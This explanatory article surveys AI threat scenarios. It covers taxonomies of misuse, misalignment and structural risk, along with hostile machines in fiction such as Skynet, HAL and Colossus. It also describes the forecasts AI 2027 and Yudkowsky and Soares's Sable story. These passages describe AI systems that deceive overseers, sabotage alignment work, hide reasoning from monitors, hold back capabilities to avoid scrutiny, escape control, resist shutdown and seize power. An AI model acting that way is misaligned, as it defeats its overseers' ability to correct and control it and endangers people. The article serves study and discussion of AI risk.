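# AI threat scenarios: who acts, why, and whether a catastrophe must mean extinction

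## What distinguishes one AI threat scenario from another?

An AI threat scenario is an account, invented or forecast, of how artificial intelligence could lead to large-scale harm. Examples include the robot uprisings of film and fiction, the scenarios that AI companies write when they decide which dangers to test their systems for, and philosophers' arguments about machines far more capable than any that exist. These accounts differ widely. The villain may be a human or a machine, or there may be no villain, and the harm ranges from a week of power grid disruption to human extinction.

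In security engineering, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat scenario* as "a set of discrete threat events" that come from one or more sources and are at least partly ordered in time. A source need not be an enemy, since NIST's *threat source* entry includes situations that may trigger a weakness by accident. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor and some AI risks have none.

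### Agents, motives and goals

The agent in a scenario is the person, institution, state or AI system that chooses the harmful actions. (Software companies use "AI agent" more narrowly, for a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser.) The agent's motive is what it wants from those actions. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve another goal. For a man who robs a bank to pay for his daughter's operation, the money is an instrumental goal and her recovery is a final one. Another man could rob the bank in the same way because he likes frightening cashiers, and free surgery would have stopped the first man but not him.

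Human motives are a poor guide to the goals a machine might have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial minds whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such goals would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve one goal as well as another. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not predict which ones engineers are likely to build.

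Scenarios also differ in how the agent regards the people it harms. A hostile agent is ready to harm others on purpose, as an end or as a means. An indifferent agent gives no weight to harm to others and so causes it as a side effect. Popular accounts mostly assume hostility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the familiar story as one in which a machine becomes conscious, turns on its creators and decides to destroy humanity. The paper argues that a badly specified objective or a careless institution is enough to cause the harm without any of this.

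### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the dangers of advanced AI into four areas. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a hacker uses one to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the paper defines it as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. For example, a system might give confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has the information that they are wrong. A mistake is harm that a system causes unknowingly, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction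 of many agents, none of whom is individually at fault, such as when a society gradually hands political and economic decisions to AI systems until people no longer control its direction.

The border between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knows, and Shah and colleagues define "know" broadly. A system knows about a factor behind its output if that factor is present somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not state it and researchers would have to find it in the internal computations. A system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A loan-approval model that marks down applicants from a minority is misaligned by their definition, though nothing in it resembles a plan. Misalignment in this sense covers far more than scheming machines, although the paper's diagram gives the driver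 of the whole category as "The AI is an adversary".

Shah and colleagues define misuse as requiring the user to act against the developer's intent, which excludes a state that builds an AI weapon in order to use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) drops this condition and counts states and corporations among the possible misusers, which seems better for identifying who does the harm. Shah and colleagues also describe their four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle a copy of it out of the laboratory, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

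*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of about 177,000 software tools for AI agents, cites mistakes in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. According to the same study, the structural risks of agents remain mostly theoretical. That contrast depends partly on how far back one traces the causes of an incident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking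 of cutting the unit. A list of incidents would probably record a machine error here and omit the pressures behind it.

### Three separate questions

Popular accounts tend to conflate who acts and why, how bad the outcome is, and whether the agent's conduct is rational given its goals. They often assume that an evil machine would cause extinction, and that any machine that caused extinction must have been evil or irrational.

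Four terms describe the outcomes. Human extinction is the death of every human. A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide, but humanity may be able to recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people survive. Scholars dispute where some of these lines should run, but the number of deaths is not enough to tell the outcomes apart. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a large, healthy population could remain disempowered permanently, while the survivors of a disaster with an enormous death toll might still recover.

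"Rational" here means only that the agent's actions are a good way of getting what it wants, given what it believes. The goal itself may be monstrous or silly. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never minds a pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it, and skill at planning is what matters most for predicting what a powerful system will do.

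Three invented machines show how the answers come apart.

Suppose a warehouse's control system hates the people who work there, and their suffering is its final goal. On the first night it gets the chance, it drives a forklift at the shift, breaking three people's legs, and loses its power supply ten minutes later. Its motive is about as bad as a motive can be, but the harm is limited to a few injuries. The attack also serves the system's own goal poorly, because it gives up every later opportunity to cause suffering.

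In one scenario, a research computer's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It bears nobody any ill will, but over some years it turns the planet's land and energy over to computing, leaving nothing for farms, and everyone dies. The computer causes human extinction out of indifference, and its behavior is rational given its goal, because it can use the land to calculate more digits and has no use for people.

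Suppose a medical AI has the goal of giving people long, safe lives. It concludes that people govern themselves badly and permanently takes control of every government. Nobody dies, and people are healthier than ever, but they have lost their influence over their own future. The takeover is rational if long, safe lives are the system's only goal, but not if it also has the goal of letting people run their own affairs, because the takeover defeats that goal. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case on a smaller scale, in which an AI city planner gives every neighbourhood the same layout, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints, believing that residents would agree "if they knew better". They classify this as misalignment even though the planner has good intentions.

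Any combination of answers is possible, even though these cases pair hatred with clumsiness and indifference with extinction. With patience and control of much more than forklifts, the hateful warehouse system could cause extinction too. The pi computer would harm nobody if it were limited to one building's electricity supply. If it instead killed everyone too early, including the technicians who keep its processors running, its calculation would stop within a week. Its motive and the death toll would be unchanged, but its conduct would be irrational. In practice, competence and severity should go together more often than not, because people would probably stop a clumsy machine long before it had killed everyone.

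### What a classification is for, and what a scenario cannot do

Sorting scenarios can reveal ones that analysts have overlooked. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they miss dangers that involve neither a culprit nor a faulty machine. Suppose that AI makes missile submarines much easier to track. A country that fears losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack then comes under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. War could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war, but the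 trains worked as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, as with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Chin extends the search by breaking each risk into seven features, including intent, whether a human or an AI system acts, and whether the harm comes from a system's competence or its failure. Anyone can then look through the combinations for those that no scenario yet covers.

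The other use of these distinctions is to decide where to aim prevention. Shah and colleagues group dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. A company can counter malicious users by vetting customers, watching for abuse and guarding its models against theft. Vetting customers achieves little if the system itself is the problem. For that case they propose closer oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access limits that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Ordinary safety engineering should deal with most mistakes. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which one developer cannot supply, and Shah and colleagues leave them out of scope. That is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but it means a danger can be named and defined without anyone working on it.

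Reducing one kind of danger can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a murderer wants.

Classifying a scenario does not show how likely it is. A scenario is a chain of events, and the whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable event. If a scenario has six steps, each 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario is about 12 per cent likely. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely, because detail makes it vivid. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy and found it in experts as well as lay people. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group of forecasters judged how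 likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations, and another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave the higher estimate, although both events cannot happen unless the suspension does. Each group saw only its own statement, so the first group had no reason to read theirs as "a suspension but no invasion".

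Sceptics, more often than believers, make the opposite error of thinking an outcome is improbable because one story leading to it is improbable. Several routes may lead to the same outcome, and four mutually exclusive stories at 12 per cent each add up to nearly half. Finding flaws in one detailed story of machine takeover therefore leaves the probability of takeover roughly unchanged. A scenario is useful when it sets out its steps separately, so that people can dispute them one by one, and Sienicki and Sienicki are strict about this. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption supports one step, but anyone who claims extinction must also explain why nobody managed to intervene and why no scattered population survived.

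## What do the hostile machines of fiction want?

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and its robots kill everyone on Earth except one ageing builder. Writers have reused the revolt of the machines ever since, but they give the machines very different reasons for it. Seven of the best-known examples have six main motives between them:

| Story | Who acts | Main motive | What happens to people |
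|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | Mass-produced artificial workers | Revolt against servitude | One man survives |
| "With Folded Hands ..." (story, 1947) | Household robots | Enforced protection | Everyone lives, with no freedom and nothing to do |
| *Colossus* (novel, 1966; film, 1970) | A missile-control computer | Enforced protection, from war | Some die in nuclear explosions; the computer rules the rest |
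| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (story, 1967) | AM, a military computer | Hatred | AM kills all but five people, and tortures those |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (film and novel, 1968) | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer | Conflicting orders | Four of five astronauts die |
| *The Terminator* and sequels (films, from 1984) | Skynet, a defence network | Self-defence | About three billion die; the survivors fight back |
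| *The Matrix* (film, 1999) | A civilisation of machines | Exploitation | Most people live in captivity without knowing it |

Assigning one motive to each story is a simplification. The workers in *R.U.R.* are creatures of artificial flesh whom a company sells by the thousand as cheap labour. Their leader, Radius, refuses to have a master and wants to be master over others. The workers spare the builder because he works with his hands, as they do. Their victory is a disaster for them because they cannot reproduce, the formula for making them has burned, and they have killed everybody who understood it.

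In *The Matrix*, machines grow human beings in pods as a source of energy and keep their minds busy with a simulated world. (This wouldn't work in reality, because a human body takes in more energy as food than it gives off as heat.) The rebel Morpheus admits that nobody remembers who started the war between people and machines. In *The Second Renaissance*, an animated prequel from 2003, a robot kills its owner to avoid being scrapped. People later bomb the country that the machines have founded, then darken the sky to cut off their solar power. The machines therefore start using people for energy in order to survive a war. One program, Agent Smith, loathes human beings, but the system he works for needs them alive, and the first simulation it built for them was a paradise.

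AM is the clearest case of hatred as a final goal. Harlan Ellison's narrator explains that its makers gave it a mind but nothing to do with it, and that it blames all of humanity. It has kept its five captives alive for 109 years because it cannot hurt them once they are dead. When they find a way to kill one another, one survives, and AM changes his body so that he cannot kill himself.

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." act without malice. Their directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they put guarding first. They take away kitchen knives, ban driving and dangerous sports, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy their control centre but fails, and they operate on his brain too.

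### Skynet, HAL and Colossus

Audiences remember that these three machines turned on their makers, but that summary leaves out most of the reasons the writers give.

CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* describes the villain of the *Terminator* films as a strategic defence network that "wakes up" and uses its control over weapons to overpower humans. The films give differing accounts of why it attacks. In the first, a soldier from the future recalls that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the network becomes self-aware in August 1997, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, calculating that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America. In the third film (2003), it attacks as soon as the military gives it control,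 although nobody has tried to switch it off.

Self-defence explains Skynet's attack on its operators, but it doesn't obviously explain a decades-long campaign against farmers in other countries unless Skynet believes, as it does in the first film, that any living human is a danger to it. The campaign also fails to protect Skynet, since by 2029 the human resistance has nearly won and Skynet resorts to sending an assassin back in time.

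HAL's killings are harder to explain, because Stanley Kubrick's film leaves their cause largely open. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna unit, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL cannot hear them, and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Frank Poole outside the ship, switches off the life support of three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let David Bowman back in, saying he would endanger the mission. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that HAL alone on board had known the real purpose of the voyage.

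Arthur C. Clarke's novel and its sequel *2010* (book 1982, film 1984) explain why HAL kills. Its designers built it to process information without distortion or concealment, and officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the two waking astronauts. The strain of this conflict produced the false report, which led to the plan to disconnect it, and HAL killed to protect the mission and itself. Self-defence was therefore a motive, but only late in the chain of events. In *2010* HAL's creator restarts it and eventually tells it the truth, including that the ship will probably not survive. HAL thanks him and helps the crew escape, which it would not have done if survival were its overriding aim.

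In the 1970 film, Colossus follows its instructions throughout. The American government gives it sole control of the nuclear arsenal and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy or frightened official can interfere. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. When the two governments become alarmed at what the machines are sharing and cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. Later, its engineers try to disarm the warheads in secret. Colossus has been watching them and explodes two missiles in their silos as a lesson.

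Colossus then announces in a broadcast that its builders wanted to prevent war and that it has done so. It offers people peace with plenty if they obey and peace with mass death if they don't. Colossus acts more rationally than Skynet, given its goal, because it kills only as many people as its threats require. It resists interference because it could not keep the peace if it were disconnected. Humanity survives, probably richer and healthier, but no longer makes any important decisions, which is disempowerment without extinction.

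### Hopes and fears in 300 works

Seven famous stories are a small sample. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, fictional and nonfictional, and sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

- much longer lives ("immortality"), and the loss of one's identity ("inhumanity");
- a life free of work ("ease"), and becoming redundant ("obsolescence");
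- the fulfilment of one's desires ("gratification"), and people becoming redundant to each other ("alienation");
- power over others ("dominance"), and AI turning against us ("uprising").

Control connects the two sides of each pair. A government that commands an unbeatable arsenal has dominance, but in *Colossus* this gives way to an uprising when the government loses command of the arsenal. "With Folded Hands ..." similarly moves from ease to obsolescence. *R.U.R.* includes both obsolescence and uprising. The factory's director hopes to free people from labour, but people have stopped having children by the time the robots revolt.

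The pairs describe what people stand to gain or lose, so they reveal little about motive. AM, Skynet and Colossus all belong under "uprising", though AM wants revenge, Skynet safety and Colossus peace. A survey of this kind also measures what people imagine, not how likely it is. Cave and Dihal warn that these perceptions may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology", but argue that they can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it.

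The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes a related project that used the same hopes and fears to frame discussion. The Society, which is Britain's national academy of science, ran the project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and more than 150 specialists attended its four workshops in 2017 and 2018. The write-up covers only the English-speaking West, particularly the UK, and is not presented as a systematic review. Japanese or Indian stories might well yield other pairs of hopes and fears. An analysis presented at the workshops used a different method, drawing on more than 100,000 film subtitles, and also identified control, or its loss, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

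The Royal Society also found that popular portrayals tend to be extreme and favour machines shaped like people. They favour the human shape partly because film and television need bodies on the screen, and an actor can play a robot more easily than a data centre.

### Two scenarios written as forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. It describes month by month a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI system better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed.

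Agent-4's motives come from its training. OpenBrain rewards it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and can tell real from apparent honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the system learns to succeed and to appear honest. As a collective, its copies want to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. They give human preferences about as much weight as most people give to those of insects. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, which happens all the time in ordinary work, but the collective wants to keep running for roughly the reasons that companies try to stay in business.

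Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to correct its goals. The story divides here. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by giving officials excellent advice, and eventually makes a deal with DeepCent's system, which has unintended goals of its own. The two machines design a third, Consensus-1, and both governments accept it as the guarantor of a peace treaty.

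By early 2030, robots run most of the economy and people live comfortably on a generous state income. Factories and solar panels spread around them for about three months, until Consensus-1 finds the people too much in the way. It kills almost everyone within hours and sends drones after the survivors.

"Indifference" describes Consensus-1 only in part. It is also hostile, since it kills people deliberately, because their lives count for nothing to it against some extra land. It scans its victims' brains, for study or possible revival, and keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures in imitation offices, where they approve of everything it does. These creatures satisfy some of the drives that Agent-4 acquired while working for people, so Consensus-1 cares about more than solar panels.

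In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models. It trains Safer-1, a weaker system that has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 still has goals that nobody intended, but its overseers can read its plans as it makes them, so they would notice any serious plot. They use Safer-1 to develop a better training method, and its successor, Safer-2, has the goals they intended. People survive because they can again check the system's goals before it is too powerful to stop.

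The danger in this ending comes more from people. Control passes to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President. Some of those near the top fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back partly out of conscience and partly for fear that their allies, or the AIs, would betray them. The two endings share the same story up to October 2027, so a single decision changes the most worrying agent from a machine to a small group of humans. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote this ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point, but they say they do not recommend it as a plan.

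They have since moved their dates in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new forecast that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, with superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo commented that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario, and that his forecasts had been longer than 2027 even when he published it. In January 2026 the group objected to press coverage of the change. It had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all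 its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The plot has also changed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, since no single company dominated the field at the start of 2026. It also departs from the slowdown ending's premise that OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's true goals and shuts it down. The group itself recommends a verified slowdown between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The group gives this "Plan A", or something like it, a 5–20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about it. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

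In the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story that they offer as just one example of how disaster might happen, as the review in Astral Codex Ten points out. In the near future, according to SuperSummary's account of the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model, Sable. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. By the book's arithmetic, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much as Sable does in that time.

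Yudkowsky and Soares leave Sable's ultimate goals vague, which fits their wider argument that training produces preferences nobody chose and nobody can foresee. Its nearer goals are clear enough. It wants to be free of Galvanic's control and to avoid attention until it is. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version, quotes the main steps. Sable's thoughts drift into a language of its own, so an alarm that worked on earlier models does not go off. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still unsolved when the book appeared, but chooses not to because the proof would make people look at Sable more closely. It words its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep.

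Sable kills people in two stages. It first escapes and causes a pandemic, which leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. Sable still needs some of them to keep its machines supplied. Once robots can do that work, it uses the planet's material for its own purposes, and nobody survives. The pandemic is a deliberate attack, but the later deaths are closer to a side effect of Sable's use of the planet.

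The story has no dates to revise, but the makers of the video changed its technology. Their Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of current models. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing systems might be enough for such a disaster, without the breakthroughs in the book.

### Does fiction mislead by giving machines human malice?

Critics fault these stories for different reasons. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), serious accounts of superintelligence treat "aggressive malevolence" as fantasy and locate the risk in indifference of the kind humans have shown to less intelligent species. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The Conversation's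 *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* objects that the Terminator has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the only thing worth worrying about.

AM is wholly malicious. Agent Smith is malicious too, and so to some extent are the robots of *R.U.R.*, who declare humanity their enemy. The other machines in the table are not. Skynet is afraid, HAL has contradictory orders, and the machines of *The Matrix* treat people as a crop. Colossus and Williamson's robots do what their makers asked, but far too thoroughly. Williamson's story appeared in 1947, so fiction has dealt with badly specified goals since at least then. The machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) commits no hostile act. People come to depend on this vast automatic system, worship it, and die when it breaks down. These are all famous works, and lower-budget films might contain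 more hateful machines.

The complaint about survival instincts does apply to Skynet, which wants to live as soon as it becomes self-aware. The films never explain why self-awareness would lead to that desire. HAL and Colossus are harder to dismiss because each has a task it cannot finish if disconnected, which gives it a reason to avoid disconnection without any evolved instinct.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* also cites Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics as a sign that people can set a machine's goals safely. The law forbids a robot to hurt people or to do nothing while they get hurt. The robots in "With Folded Hands ..." follow nearly the same directive, and its clause about inaction leads them to confiscate the knives.

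Fiction does seem to mislead about tactics. Skynet attacks within moments of the attempt to switch it off, HAL starts killing while one astronaut can still reach its circuits, and Colossus announces its rule on television. A plot needs a fight that people might win. The machines in the two forecasts flatter, wait and conceal what they can do, and by the time they act the outcome is already settled. AI 2027 does suggest a link between the two kinds of story, remarking in passing that science-fiction tropes seem to find their way into the behaviour of real systems trained on human writing.

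Fiction also leaves survivors unusually often, because the last scene needs a character. Somebody is still alive at the end of every story in the table, even if it is only one old builder or a creature without a mouth.

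## How do researchers sort scenarios by who acts and whether harm is meant?

Researchers who want to prevent an AI disaster need a list of who or what could cause one. Since 2015 they have published dozens of schemes for sorting scenarios. Many of these sort by who causes the harm and whether anyone intends it, yet they can classify the same scenario very differently.

### Cause, timing and power

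*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, presents an early scheme that sorts AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause can be someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or the system's changes to itself, which makes eight categories. A programmer, or a janitor with access, who sabotages a system in the laboratory belongs under "on purpose, before deployment". A hacker who later reverses a sign in a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause as many cancers as possible, belongs under "on purpose, after deployment". The "environment" categories cover unusual cases, such as an AI system that astronomers decode from an alien radio signal, or a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping a machine friendly.

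Yampolskiy thinks a machine that becomes self-aware and rebels, as in films, is probably the least likely route to dangerous AI. He worries most about people who build a malicious system on purpose, since they can also give it every other kind of defect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four similar causes but defines "environmental" more usefully, to cover the commercial and military races that push people into deploying unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

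Timing is a poor guide to how powerful an AI is, so *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses a grid with rows for AI power and columns for the location of agency. The rows are narrow, young and mature AI. Narrow AI is good at one kind of task. Young AI is slightly more capable than people and can improve itself, but still has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and perhaps much of the galaxy. The columns show whether the disaster results from the choices of people, the AI system, both together, many agents, or no one.

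Human agency has three columns. "Error" covers blunders by programmers and operators, such as a wrong command to a robotic army. "Terror" covers people who mean to do harm, from hackers and doomsday cults to states that build AI weapons. The third column covers people who "rationally" take risks, such as the owner of an AI company who puts profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same risk. If a hundred scientists each independently accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for the sake of a famous experiment, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

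The paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, is in the grid cell where "non-aligned AI" meets mature AI. The next column contains a machine that misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and covers the universe in smiley faces. Some columns have no agent. They include an advice-giving system whose recommendation looks good but turns out badly, and catastrophes that happen because nobody built the AI system that could have prevented them.

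Turchin and Denkenberger chose these two dimensions for practical reasons. AI systems gain power over time, so a scenario's row roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and its column shows where to aim prevention. But the rows assume a particular course of events. Three of the four stages of young AI involve a machine that turns on its makers, one that has turned but is still locked in, and one that has escaped onto the internet and is hiding. A scenario in which thousands of companies gradually hand their work over to ordinary software would not fit any of these three stages at any point.

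### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by who is accountable for the technology. They borrow a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work through a series of questions about its possible causes. If the answers to each question cover every case, the endpoints must cover every case too. Critch and Russell start from AI harming a whole society and go through five yes-or-no questions. The first "no" settles the type:

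| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies together knock over $1 trillion off US shares in minutes |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Researchers generate hate speech to test a filter, and the collection leaks |
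| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users reward advice that makes them nervous, and a whole population becomes distrustful |
| Did they intend the technology to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system running although its staff suspect that it harms users |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals turn delivery drones into weapons |

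If all five answers are "yes", the harm is Type 6, state weaponization. Apart from the flash crash, the examples are invented.

The main story for Type 1 describes a "production web" that no one designed or intended. Management software gradually takes over companies in nearly every industry, and the most automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees on the answer, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out.

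Critch and Russell's five questions are all about people, so a machine's own goals don't affect how a scenario is classified. A superintelligent machine's attempt to exterminate humanity would be Type 3 if its makers had thought the machine safe, and Type 4 if they had known of the danger and gone ahead. This classification is useful to a regulator, who can fine a company but not a rogue machine, though it is an odd way to describe such an event.

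### Five kinds of omnicide

Two years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) proposed a narrower scheme in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. It covers only omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, and sorts them first by whether there was an intent to kill. If there was none, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, the scheme classifies it by who held the intent: a state, an institution such as a company, one or more individuals, or an AI system itself.

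A scenario may fit more than one class, so Critch and Tsimerman put it into the first that fits, in the order just given. Suppose a government orders an AI system to destroy a neighbouring country, and the system, which already intended to kill people, uses the opportunity to kill everyone. Both the government and the AI system intend to kill, but states come before AI systems in the list, so this is classed as an omnicide by a state.

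A second rule covers people who mean to kill some but not all. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if an intention to kill one group of people ends in the death of nearly everyone. They base this on the criminal law doctrine of transferred intent, under which a man who shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander may be guilty of murdering the bystander. Applying the doctrine to the whole species stretches it a long way.

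The researchers illustrate each class with a story. In the story for the unintentional class, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them because they listen patiently and keep secrets, and many robots, taught by their owners or makers, argue that they are sentient. More and more jurisdictions give some robots legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and people soon become a minority of both consumers and voters.

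In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest, but they have no money or political power. Some try violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years, most of the others starve. Many characters in the story regard this as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

The story about states describes a border war. Countries automate their mines, farms and factories until they hardly need to trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. Tens of millions of drones guard the borders, controlled by AI systems that can coordinate them faster than any human officer. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write their red lines into the drones' instructions. One small violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Reversing the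 process is technically difficult and makes leaders look weak. The machines keep fighting while the populations behind them die out, and the pattern spreads until almost nobody is left. The omnicide is intentional under transferred intent because the leaders prepared to kill, even though none of them wanted this outcome.

Critch and Tsimerman's own stories are hard to classify under these rules. In the farmland story, the machines kill the violent protesters on purpose. The story still counts as unintentional only because most people die of hunger, not as a result of those killings. A strict reader could reply that the protesters were the last people who might have brought the farms back. In the story for the AI class, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and people who accept their rule fight a world war against people who reject it. The machines' side wins and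 the machines later use the survivors as raw material. No human in this story intends omnicide, but human soldiers do intend to kill other humans. If the final extermination counts as a result of their war, the first-match rule moves the story out of the AI class.

### What the literature blames

Some researchers at MIT and elsewhere have sorted the schemes themselves. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe a database of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 published frameworks. They code each risk in three ways:

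- **Entity** is whoever makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk: humans or an AI system.
- **Intent** depends on whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing** is before or after deployment.

Each has a third value, "other", for risks that fit neither description or are too vague to place. Under entity, "other" also includes harm from people and AI systems interacting. The database's website, MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses slightly looser wording, "some other reason or ambiguous".

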